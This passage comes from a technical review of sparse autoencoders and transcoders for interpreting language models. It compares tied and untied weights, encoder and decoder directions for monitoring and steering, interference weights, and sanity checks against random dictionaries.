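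A clean switch-off also doesn't show that a latent is correct. In the absorbing solution for "short", each of the two latents has encoder and decoder directions with a dot product of 1. Subtracting the "short" latent turns it off completely, but also removes the "starts with S" component.

### Does a network read features along their own directions?

Supporters of tying have also argued that it resembles how a network would use a feature. A neuron in the next layer takes the dot product of the activation vector with its incoming weights, so it could read a feature if those weights pointed in the feature's direction.

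A neuron's incoming weights could equally well point along d_1 − 0.6 d_2, and they would have to if the neuron were to respond to feature 1 but not to feature 2. An untied latent with a ReLU performs the same kind of calculation. The argument therefore supports keeping the encoder simple, as Bricken and colleagues wanted, but not tying it to the decoder.

### The cost of a single direction

In a tied autoencoder, each unit of latent j's decoder direction in the input adds d_i·d_j to the projection for latent i. This term is zero only if the two decoder directions are perpendicular. If the features' directions are not perpendicular, eliminating the term makes at least one decoder direction wrong.

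In the earlier two-feature example, d_2 = (0.6, 0.8). With a tied ReLU encoder, no biases and the correct directions for both latents, one unit of feature 1 gives activations of 1 and 0.6. The reconstruction is (1.36, 0.48) instead of (1, 0), a squared error of 0.36.

Changing latent 2's direction to (0, 1) makes the reconstruction perfect for every mixture of the two features, because the latents' directions are now perpendicular. But latent 2 is now 37 degrees away from feature 2, and one unit of feature 2 activates latent 1 at 0.6 and latent 2 at 0.8. An untied autoencoder can have perfect reconstruction, correct decoder directions and one active latent per feature together.

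Tying the encoder and decoder weights leaves each latent with only one direction to interpret, but that direction may be a compromise between representing the latent's feature and avoiding interference from other features. This weakens the argument that tying removes ambiguity.

The activation rule affects how much sharing weights hurts the autoencoder. Under TopK, competition between latents can partly replace a separate encoder direction, but it can't correct the activation sizes of latents that fire together.

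### Is the extra sparsity worth having?

In an online discussion of the toy experiments on absorption, one commenter called untied weights a "weird hack" but added that autoencoders for real models are much less sparse without them. Chanin replied that sparsity gained through absorption is not an improvement. A language model may also track properties such as "noun" or "verb" that apply to a large share of tokens, and an autoencoder would need latents that fire often to represent them correctly. The commenter responded that the latents of untied autoencoders are mostly interpretable and useful, and suggested that both designs might be the wrong way to infer sparse features.

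Both sides describe something that can happen. An untied encoder can use one fewer active latent correctly, by cancelling interference between two overlapping features, or incorrectly, by merging two features, as in the "short" example. L0 falls in both cases, so a lower L0 can't show which has occurred. Chanin also asked for a firing pattern in which untied weights give correct latents and tied weights don't. Two strongly overlapping features that often occur alone are a candidate, as the calculation above shows.

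Chanin's later toy experiments varied the number of latents. With eight latents for four independent, perpendicular features, an untied autoencoder used one spare latent for two features occurring together and another to duplicate an existing latent. A tied autoencoder learned the four features and left its other latents inactive.

When the features were independent, tied and untied autoencoders with five latents for 20 perpendicular features both recovered the five features that contributed most to the reconstruction. Chanin then made a sixth feature, which had no latent, co-occur with two of the five. In the tied autoencoder, the latents for those two each acquired part of the missing feature and a negative component of the other's feature. This is a form of hedging, and tying can't prevent it because hedging affects the encoder and decoder equally.

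The result may also explain why Chanin found problems similar to absorption in tied JumpReLU autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, despite hoping they would be free of it. Chanin thinks the model probably has more features than the autoencoder has latents. If so, tying would remove one kind of mixing and leave another.

### Comparisons on language models

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) mainly studies tied autoencoders whose decoder directions have only a few nonzero entries, but it also compares tied and untied autoencoders without that restriction. Both reconstruct the 512-dimensional residual stream at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 latents with 64 active at a time. The figures are averages over three training runs.

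| Measure | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.388 | 0.342 |
| Share of the model's loss recovered | 0.937 | 0.947 |
| Latents that never fired in the test | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Storage | 8,210 KiB | 16,402 KiB |

The first measure is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the activation vector. Tying the weights made it 13% larger, or about 29% more squared error.

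The second measure is 1 if the language model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from the real activations, and 0 if it does no better than with every activation set to zero. The tied reconstructions score 0.937 and add about 0.59 to the model's loss, while the untied ones score 0.947 and add about 0.49, so the added loss is nearly a fifth larger with tying. The two scores look close because setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much, from 3.44 to 12.73.

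Training lasted only 5,000 steps, on activations from 200,000 tokens, and the untied encoder started as the decoder's transpose. Longer training might therefore have increased the difference between the two designs. But the comparison gives both autoencoders the same number of latents, so the tied one uses less memory. With equal memory, it could have about 8,000 latents, which might make up some of the difference.

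Mendoza-Smith's results also show that untying the weights corrects only part of the error made by a single encoder pass. In one training run, orthogonal matching pursuit on the untied autoencoder's decoder lowered the relative error from 0.343 to 0.270, a larger reduction than the 0.046 from untying the weights. However, the search processed tokens more than 10,000 times more slowly than the encoder.

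*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) compared tied and untied autoencoders with 16,384 latents on residual-stream activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Tying again left fewer latents silent but made the reconstruction worse. Mendoza-Smith also used residual-stream activations, so both results are evidence against Cunningham and colleagues' finding that tying does no harm on such activations. Mendoza-Smith used one of the same language models as Cunningham and colleagues, but with TopK instead of an L1 penalty.

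These comparisons show that tying the weights worsens reconstruction, but none of them measured whether the latents matched the model's own features. Tying could still be worthwhile if the tied latents matched those features more closely.

### Starting with the same directions

Gao and colleagues started each latent's encoder and decoder weights in the same random direction, then let the two change independently during training. Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the same strategy at about the same time.

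Starting the encoder and decoder with the same directions was meant to prevent dead latents, which stop firing. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, but only 7% died in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents. They credit most of the improvement to the shared starting directions and an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the other latents miss. On GPT-2 Small, the shared start also substantially lowered the reconstruction error.

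A calculation with one latent suggests why the start matters. If only this latent fires, with activation f, the squared error is

‖x − f d‖² = ‖x‖² − 2f (d·x) + f².

If the encoder direction equals d and there is no bias, f is d·x, so the error is ‖x‖² − f². The latent reduces the error from the first step, so training favors keeping it. If d is a random direction unrelated to the encoder direction, d·x is close to zero on average, and the error is about ‖x‖² + f². The latent then makes the reconstruction worse whenever it fires, so the quickest way to reduce the error is to make it fire less.

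Permanent tying is therefore not necessary to get the benefit of fewer dead latents.

### Fixing the dot product

Brzozowski and Chung's aligned training, described earlier, keeps more of the tied design. It fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1 but lets the directions differ otherwise. For Pythia-160M, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions, this removes one of the 768 free numbers in each encoder direction, while tying removes all of them. Latents can still be ablated cleanly, as with tied weights, because f (1 − e·d) is zero.

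The constraint gave better reconstruction and fewer dead latents than full tying. Compared with ordinary untied training, it improved reconstruction at matched sparsity on both language models. It also cut the share of dead latents to nearly zero, from about 20% in standard ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 latents. Autoencoders trained from different seeds also became more alike. These results suggest that tying helps because it keeps the dot product fixed, but hurts because it forces the two directions to be parallel.

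The advantage was smaller in a test of how well latents separate two concepts. Researchers train a classifier to predict a person's profession from data in which profession correlates with gender, then remove the latents that represent gender. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training did slightly better at an L0 up to about 110, and aligned training did better above that.

Brzozowski and Chung chose the value of 1 partly because latents with dot products near 1 in ordinary autoencoders tend to be better. The dot product had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely a larger dictionary reproduced the latent, but only 0.32 with how well a language model could explain it. It therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in explanation scores.

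One reason it predicts so little may be that wrong latents, such as the absorbing ones for "short", can satisfy the constraint exactly.

### Penalising the difference

A penalty can discourage a latent's encoder and decoder directions from diverging while still allowing them to differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) initializes the encoder as the decoder's transpose and penalizes the size of the weights in both matrices. If every decoder direction has length one, a penalty on squared weights is constant for the decoder, so it affects only the encoder.

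Such a penalty favours parallel directions, because the further an encoder direction tilts away from d, the longer it must be to keep its dot product with d at 1. At a cosine of 0.5, the penalty is four times as large as for parallel directions. The encoder direction will tilt only if the tilt reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

For the best linear readout, a penalty of κ‖e‖² has the same effect as adding κ to the noise variance. In the noiseless two-feature example, κ = 1 raises the cosine between e_1 and d_1 from 0.8 to 0.96, as a noise variance of 1 did. But the penalty also shortens e_1, so one unit of feature 1 gives a reading of only 0.45. An L1 penalty causes similar shrinkage.

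Chanin suggests a loss term that keeps the encoder and decoder similar but lets them differ slightly. One version would use the penalty κ‖e − d‖² instead. In the same example, this gives e_1 the same direction but twice the length, so the reading is 0.90. Setting κ to zero gives an ordinary untied autoencoder, and a very large κ gives a tied one.

No value of κ can penalize bad tilts without also penalizing good ones. Suppose two decoder directions have cosine similarity ρ, and the encoder removes the overlap completely while keeping the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors at 1. The penalty for each latent is then κρ²/(1 − ρ²), whether the overlap comes from two real features with similar directions or from one latent absorbing part of another. A penalty strong enough to prevent the absorption would also stop the encoder from cancelling an equal amount of genuine interference.

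## Which direction should be used to interpret, monitor or steer?

With untied weights, each latent has separate encoder and decoder directions, and which one to use depends on the task. Steering calls for the decoder direction because it adds a vector to the model's activations, while monitoring calls for the encoder direction because it has to detect the feature. Interpreting a latent takes both, because the text that makes it fire can have little to do with its effect on the model's output.

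### Reading tokens off the weights

A language model turns each input token into a vector, called its embedding. At the other end, it multiplies its final activation vector by one output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The results, called logits, determine which token it predicts next. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* uses both sets of vectors to interpret latents without running any text through the model. For a latent with encoder direction e and decoder direction d, each token gets two scores:

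- encoder projection: e · (the token's embedding)
- decoder projection: N(d) · (the token's output vector)

N is the normalisation that the model applies just before computing the logits. If a token has a high encoder projection, its embedding helps activate the latent. The latent makes the model more likely to predict tokens with a high decoder projection.

The paper counts a latent as token-related if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One such latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". The table shows how the share of token-related latents varies with depth.

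| Model | By encoder projection | By decoder projection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Very high in the first layers, negligible after the first third | Near zero in the first layers, over 50% in the last |
| Gemma-2 (2B and 9B) | High in the first and last layers, lower in between | Same shape, averaging about 25% |

Gemma-2 uses the same vectors for embeddings and outputs, and its latents have fairly similar encoder and decoder directions. Projecting the encoder direction onto the embeddings is therefore nearly the same calculation as projecting the decoder direction onto the output vectors, so agreement between the two can't show that a latent both recognises and predicts the same tokens. Llama-3.1 has separate embedding and output vectors, and its projections distinguish early latents that recognise input tokens from late latents that predict output tokens.

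The percentages depend on the cut-offs, which the paper sets at the median of one chosen layer. Raising the cut-offs to the 75th percentile lowers the average for the decoder projection in Gemma-2-9B from 26% to 10%, while lowering them to the 25th percentile raises it to about 50%. The pattern across layers hardly changes.

The paper tested whether decoder projections predict real effects by setting each token-related latent's activation to zero on the text that activated it most. The control was a latent that failed all three criteria, had a decoder direction of similar length and fired on the same token. Zeroing the token-related latent changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, while zeroing the control changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13. The token-related latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

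Part of this difference comes from the design of the test. The logit belongs to the token that the first latent promotes most, and the control has no particular connection to that token. Matching the lengths of the decoder directions also doesn't make the removed vectors equal in size, because their size depends on the activations too, and each token-related latent was at its peak activation. The effects are still large in absolute terms, since a change of 0.8 in a logit changes the token's odds by a factor of about 2.2.

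Setting a latent's activation to zero removes the vector that the decoder adds, but it doesn't show what would have activated the latent, so this experiment can't test the encoder projection.

The decoder projection does not identify about three quarters of Gemma-2's latents as token-related. Some of them may work through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The paper projected decoder directions onto the next layer's attention weights to find latents that should make attention concentrate on a few targets. Removing one of these latents changed the attention pattern a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a control, depending on the layer. A list of the tokens a latent promotes would not show this effect.

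### Describing causes and effects

Most published descriptions of latents come from a language model that has seen the passages on which each latent fires most strongly, so they describe what the encoder detects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares them with two kinds of description based on a latent's effects. One uses the tokens with the highest and lowest decoder projections, and the other uses the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers amplified the latent.

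The researchers then amplified each latent while a model wrote short texts, and did the same with two random latents. GPT-4o mini had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives the results for residual-stream latents of Gemma-2-2B.

| Basis of the description | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Text that activates the latent | 49.2% |
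| Decoder projection | 56.5% |
| Changes in logits | 54.9% |

Descriptions based on activating text better predicted which inputs would make a latent fire. Combining the sources gave the best results on both tests.

The combination helps, for example, with a latent that fires mainly on text about business and competition but promotes words related to war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the descriptions from activating text and from the decoder by hand for 100 latents. The two descriptions were similar for 41 latents and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, the decoder description was either a more general version of the concept or a different aspect of it.

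The decoder can also provide clues to what the encoder detects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma-2 latents with no known activating text and wrote prompts based on the latents' output descriptions and the tokens they promote. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents but only 9% of the MLP latents. In most successful cases, the prompt was just the beginning-of-text marker followed by one of the promoted tokens. The researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per latent, so some of the successes may be accidental.

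### Steering with the decoder direction

The two-feature example shows why steering should use the decoder direction. Adding d_1 = (1, 0) to an activation vector adds one unit of feature 1. Adding the encoder direction e_1 = (1, −0.75) instead adds 1.56 units of feature 1 and removes 0.94 units of feature 2. The −0.75 component of e_1 cancels interference from feature 2 during detection, but it causes an unwanted change to feature 2 during steering.

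Even when a decoder direction adds the right feature, the model may not write about the corresponding concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates detection from influence with two scores, both of which use the 20 tokens with the highest decoder projections.

- The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20.
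- The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of the highest-ranked of these tokens after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

Among 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, those in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few latents scored high on both.

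A latent in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The decoder direction apparently added the right information, but the model used it as information about the text so far rather than as a word to produce next. A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

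Arad and colleagues measured steering by counting how many of the 20 tokens appeared in each generated text. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing latents at random made no significant difference. The output score is based on the same list of tokens as this measure, so some agreement between them is unsurprising.

AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is a more independent test. Its score combines ratings of how well a text includes the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the user's instruction. The table gives scores for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

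| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Autoencoder, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but this compares their filtered results with Wu and colleagues' earlier scores. In their own rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The benchmark pairs each concept with one latent, so filtering out latents also removes concepts, while the scores for other methods cover every concept. The results support using the output score to choose latents for steering, but they are weaker evidence that autoencoders steer as well as supervised methods.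 Prompting the model still did much better.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested another common selection method, choosing the latents whose activations correlate best with the desired behaviour. Across several tasks and steering methods, the top-ranked latents were not the best set for steering. Latents similarly close to a probe's direction for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests including these neighbours even when they rank lower.

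### A matching direction that never fires

A monitor relies on a latent firing when its feature is present. Researchers often judge whether an autoencoder has recovered a feature by looking for a decoder direction with high cosine similarity to the feature's direction, but this does not test the encoder, which determines when the latent fires.

Bal measured how often the two disagree in the toy network described earlier, which represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. Bal compared a good TopK autoencoder (k = 4) with a degraded one (k = 13). The audit followed these steps for every feature.

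1. Find the decoder direction with the highest cosine to the feature's direction, ignoring the sign. Count the feature as recovered if the cosine is at least 0.90.
2. Present inputs that contain only this feature, and record how often the matched latent fires.
3. Set the latent to zero on these inputs, and measure how far the network's output for the feature falls.
4. On inputs without the feature, add the decoder direction with the correct sign, and measure how far the output for the feature rises.

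Bal measured specificity by dividing each effect by the average effect on the other features. A value near 1 means the intervention affected the chosen feature about as much as the others, on average.

In the good autoencoder, all 22 features counted as recovered. For two of them, the matched latent did not fire on any of 500 inputs, even though the cosines were above 0.999, so setting these latents to zero had no effect. Steering along the same decoder directions worked very well, with specificities of 310 and 203.

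This happened because the toy network had stored some features as antipodal pairs, which share an axis but point in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998, and latent 78 was the best match for both. Its decoder direction pointed along feature 1, so feature 1 gave it a positive pre-activation and it fired every time. Feature 8 gave it a negative pre-activation, which the encoder set to zero. Steering towards feature 8 worked because Bal gave the latent a negative activation, which its encoder could never produce.

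The failure therefore comes from the cut-off, not the encoder direction. A monitor that read latent 78's pre-activation would get a clearly negative number whenever feature 8 was present alone.

Bal concludes that the autoencoder had learned one latent for each shared axis, but its low reconstruction error makes this unlikely. Feature 8 was present on 5% of inputs, with a strength drawn evenly from 0 to 1, so its average squared strength when present was a third. If its direction had length close to one, failing to reconstruct it would add about 0.017 to the average squared error, which is more than the total error of about 0.011 that Bal reports for this kind of autoencoder. Other latents were probably reconstructing feature 8, and one of them might have worked as a monitor. The audit covered only the latent with the highest unsigned cosine.

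### What the audit's percentages mean

According to Bal's abstract, up to 77% of recovered features in the degraded autoencoder were inert, meaning that the matched latent never fired. The figure comes from a first run in which 17 of the 22 matched pairs were inert. Only about a tenth of the features in that autoencoder met the 0.90 cosine threshold for recovery, so most of those 17 did not count as recovered. One inert feature did meet it, with a cosine of 0.92.

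| Autoencoder | Pairs counted | Inert |
|---|---|---|
| Good (k = 4) | 22 recovered features | 2 |
| Degraded (k = 13), first run | 22 matched pairs, mostly below the bar | 17 |
| Degraded (k = 13), rerun | 18 recovered features | 3 |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 concepts above a lower bar of 0.5 | 1 |

The rerun used settings that made training exactly repeatable on one machine, which led to different weights. Its k = 13 autoencoder recovered 18 of the 22 features, so by this measure it was much less degraded than the first. All three inert features belonged to antipodal pairs. On a different operating system, a fourth feature became inert because its latent was so close to the TopK cut-off that tiny rounding differences decided whether it fired.

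For GPT-2 Small, Bal used a published autoencoder and 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and cartography, each with eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that didn't. The true feature directions are unknown, so the audit used the difference between the two groups' average activations in their place. Only seven concepts met even the lowered threshold. One of the seven latents was inert, which is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to nearly 60%.

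The concept directions may also have been poor. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with a positive cosine for some and a negative cosine for others. Bal could not determine whether this came from the autoencoder or from how the audit estimated the directions.

The audit supports checking that a latent fires on examples that contain the feature before using the latent as a monitor. This requires only one pass through the encoder, and Bal's check would have caught all the antipodal cases. Checking that the latent fires only for that feature also requires examples without the feature.

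### Allowing negative activations

Another response is to let the encoder keep both signs. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that sparsity does not require activations to be positive. They start from the classical approach of solving for a sparse code on each input, but take only one step of a standard algorithm, starting from a code of all zeros. This step computes Dᵀ(x − b), the projections of the centred activation vector onto the decoder directions, and then applies a cut-off. Replacing Dᵀ with a separately learned matrix gives an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

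The rule for the cut-off depends on the penalty and on whether the code may be negative.

| Sparsity rule | Negative values allowed? | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total size (L1) | No | ReLU with a shift |
| Penalty on the number of active latents | No | JumpReLU |
| At most k active latents | No | TopK |
| At most k active latents | Yes | AbsTopK |

Because AbsTopK selects by magnitude, a latent can be active with either sign. In one trained autoencoder, one latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". An ordinary autoencoder would need two latents with opposite decoder directions to do this. In Bal's toy network, a signed latent 78 could indicate feature 1 with positive values and feature 8 with negative ones.

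Zhu et al. (ICLR 2026) trained autoencoders on four language models and found that AbsTopK usually reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU. They also steered Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B at two layers each to improve their scores on HarmBench, a safety benchmark. AbsTopK scored higher than both alternatives at all four layers and did less damage to general knowledge. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, for example, steering raised the HarmBench score from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK.

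Steering along the difference between the average activations on two sets of labelled examples is simpler and worked about as well as AbsTopK. It had a higher safety score at three of the four layers, while AbsTopK matched or beat it on general knowledge. None of these differences was larger than one point.

Not every study has found the reconstruction advantage. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, AbsTopK reconstructed both language and vision activations worse than TopK did, but it produced the most stable dictionaries of those tested. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflicting results.

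A signed latent also needs two labels unless its ends are opposites. "Man" and "woman" form a natural contrast, but a network may put two unrelated features at opposite ends of one axis because they rarely occur together. The sign then shows only which feature is stronger. If both are present at equal strength, the latent is zero, as both latents in an ordinary pair would be.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps signed activations but replaces the fixed k with separate learned thresholds for the positive and negative ends of an axis, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens.

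### Transcoders read and write in different places

In all the designs so far, a latent's encoder and decoder refer to the same activation vector. A transcoder has the same equations as a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU, but it takes the activation vector that enters an MLP layer and is trained to predict the vector that the MLP produces. Its encoder directions therefore describe what triggers a piece of computation, and its decoder directions describe the result.

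There is no reason to expect a transcoder latent's encoder and decoder directions to match, even without superposition. For example, a latent might detect a country's name and add information about its capital. A low cosine similarity between the two directions would then not be a response to interference or a sign of absorption, and tying the weights would make no sense.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They judged 41 of 50 random latents in one transcoder to be interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 in an autoencoder trained on the same MLP's inputs. The raters did not know whether a latent came from the transcoder or the autoencoder.

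Their main purpose was to trace how latents in different layers affect one another. Suppose that latent i in an earlier transcoder fires with activation f_i. It adds the vector f_i d_i to the residual stream, which a later latent j projects onto its encoder direction e_j. The direct contribution of latent i to the pre-activation of latent j is therefore

f_i (d_i · e_j),

ignoring any normalisation between the layers. The activation f_i depends on the input, but the dot product d_i · e_j depends only on the weights. It is the connection weight from latent i to latent j.

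Ordinary autoencoders placed before and after an MLP do not give a fixed weight of this kind, because an earlier latent affects a later one through the MLP's neurons, and which neurons are active depends on the input. Transcoders replace that nonlinear step with latents whose inputs and outputs are both linear. Tracing a path through attention also requires multiplying by the attention layer's weights.

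The encoder projection also connects tokens directly to latents. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of a latent's encoder direction with each token's embedding. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent detects Eastern European and especially Polish surnames.

### Interference between layers

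Superposition adds false connections to these weights. Suppose that three earlier latents have the decoder directions from the three-feature example, d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and d_3 = (0, 1), and that a later latent should respond only to feature 1. If the later latent's encoder direction is d_1, its connection weights are 1, 0.6 and 0. If its encoder direction is e_1 = (1, −0.75), the weights are 1, 0 and −0.75. Using e_1 instead of d_1 removes the false connection from feature 2 but creates one from feature 3.

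A researcher who saw the weight of −0.75 might conclude that the network uses feature 3 to suppress the later latent. As before, the connection has no effect when feature 3 occurs alone, but it lowers the latent's activation from 1 to 0.25 when features 1 and 3 occur together at strength 1. Whether this matters depends on how often the two features occur together in real text, which the weights don't show.

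With more latents than dimensions, no choice of encoder directions can remove all such connections, because the rank limit on W_enc W_dec applies here too. Many connection weights therefore have values that serve no purpose in the network and could not be set independently of the others.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the problem in small networks where they knew which connections were useful. When they trained pairs of networks from different random seeds, the useful weights agreed within each pair, while the interference weights were largely independent. In more realistic versions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights did not separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

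*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found the same problem in a trained transformer with one layer. The researchers replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, latents and logits. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connection weights. They measured each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changed the model's predictions, and estimated whether the weight made the predictions better or worse.

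The largest direct connection from the token "IN" was to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse. The weight from "IN" to "E", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", was smaller but useful. One transcoder latent that responds to the ends of French and other European words had its largest output weights on Arabic-script tokens. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest output weights were sensible and helpful.

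Encoder weights can mislead in the same way. Another latent fires strongly only on newline tokens, but identifying it from its encoder projection alone would give the wrong answer. Its direct connection from the newline token is weak, and its most negative weights are from other whitespace tokens. Its largest positive weights are from positions in the text, but a separate contribution from attention mostly cancels these, leaving a nearly constant amount.

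These cases are also a reason for caution about token lists from larger models. Each score in such a list is a connection weight between a latent and a token, so a token may rank near the top only because of interference. The ablations on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 partly guard against this because they measured the change in the top token's logit on real text. But that text was chosen to activate the latent, whether or not the promoted token was a plausible continuation, so a large change could still be harmful.

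One way to avoid the problem is to study one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers, and graphs the connections that are active on a chosen prompt. Latents that don't fire on the prompt are left out, along with their connections. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for using such graphs. However, each graph explains the model's behavior on only one prompt.

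For a general account, one could discard the connections that have little effect on real data. In the one-layer model, removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Most of the remaining highly effective weights were helpful, though some were harmful. The helpful connections still outnumbered the original model's parameters.

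## Do decoder directions match the features the model itself uses?

When researchers steer a language model with a latent, or trace the latent's connections to other latents, they treat the latent's decoder direction as one that the model itself uses. Nobody has a list of the model's true features to check this against. The argument for it depends on three assumptions: the model represents each feature as a fixed direction, only a few features are active at once, and a sparse dictionary with a low reconstruction error must therefore contain those directions.

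### Are features fixed directions?

A decoder reconstructs activations by adding directions together, so its directions can match the model's features only if the model also combines features by addition. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, treats this additivity as more important than whether each feature is one-dimensional. Most existing methods could adapt to multidimensional features, but not to features that don't combine by addition.

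Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives evidence against additivity. In a decoder, doubling a latent's activation can only mean more of the same feature, but Hewitt trained one steering vector that steered a language model towards a different task when added at each of four lengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

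Hewitt found these vectors by searching for ones that behaved this way. They show that a model's later layers can respond to a direction very nonlinearly, but not that the features the model itself writes work like this. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined what makes a direction natural, and that there is no better reason to call autoencoder directions natural. Hewitt accepts that the model may use some directions linearly.

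### Good reconstruction from a random dictionary

Even if features are fixed directions, many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. For any invertible m-by-m matrix R, the decoder W_dec R with the code R⁻¹f gives the same reconstruction as W_dec with f. Sparsity rules out most choices of R. But the uniqueness theorems described earlier assume perfect reconstruction, and trained autoencoders always leave some error. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time made a language model predict text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth of the compute.

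A random dictionary reconstructs activations surprisingly well if some error is allowed. Suppose activation vectors have no structure, so each x is a random unit vector in 2,304 dimensions. The dictionary contains 73,728 random unit directions, and the encoder projects x onto all of them and keeps the 160 largest projections.

1. A typical projection is about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.021 in size, but the 160 largest have an average square of about 0.0043.
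2. Multiply each selected direction by its projection and add up the results to get a vector y. The dot product of x and y is the sum of the squared projections, about 0.69.
3. The parts of the selected directions that are perpendicular to x are random, so their squared lengths add up, to about 0.69 again. The squared length of y is therefore about 0.69² + 0.69 ≈ 1.17.
4. Scaled by the best constant, y explains 0.69²/1.17, or about 41%, of the squared length of x.

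A fixed set of 160 random directions would explain only 160/2304, or 7%, of the variance. The rest of the 41% comes from the encoder selecting different directions for each input. These data contain no features, so the score can't be evidence that the autoencoder found any.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in data that do contain features. They generated activation vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. When every feature was equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders did about as badly.

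TopK, however, recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data, so the data contained enough information to identify the directions. The other designs learned dictionaries that reconstructed the data fairly well without those directions. The task is hard for a one-pass encoder because, with 20 active features and typical overlaps of 0.1, interference on a projection is about half as strong as a real feature.

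TopK lost most of its advantage when some features were much more common than others, as in real text. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. TopK also recovered features best when Korznikov and colleagues tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated. Matryoshka did worst in that test, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best on the same benchmark. The ranking therefore seems to depend on how each team trained the autoencoders.

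### Freezing one half of the autoencoder

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests could tell a trained autoencoder from one that had been prevented from learning properly. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at random values, and only the encoder and biases learn.
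- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay at random values, and the decoder and thresholds learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** both matrices learn, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

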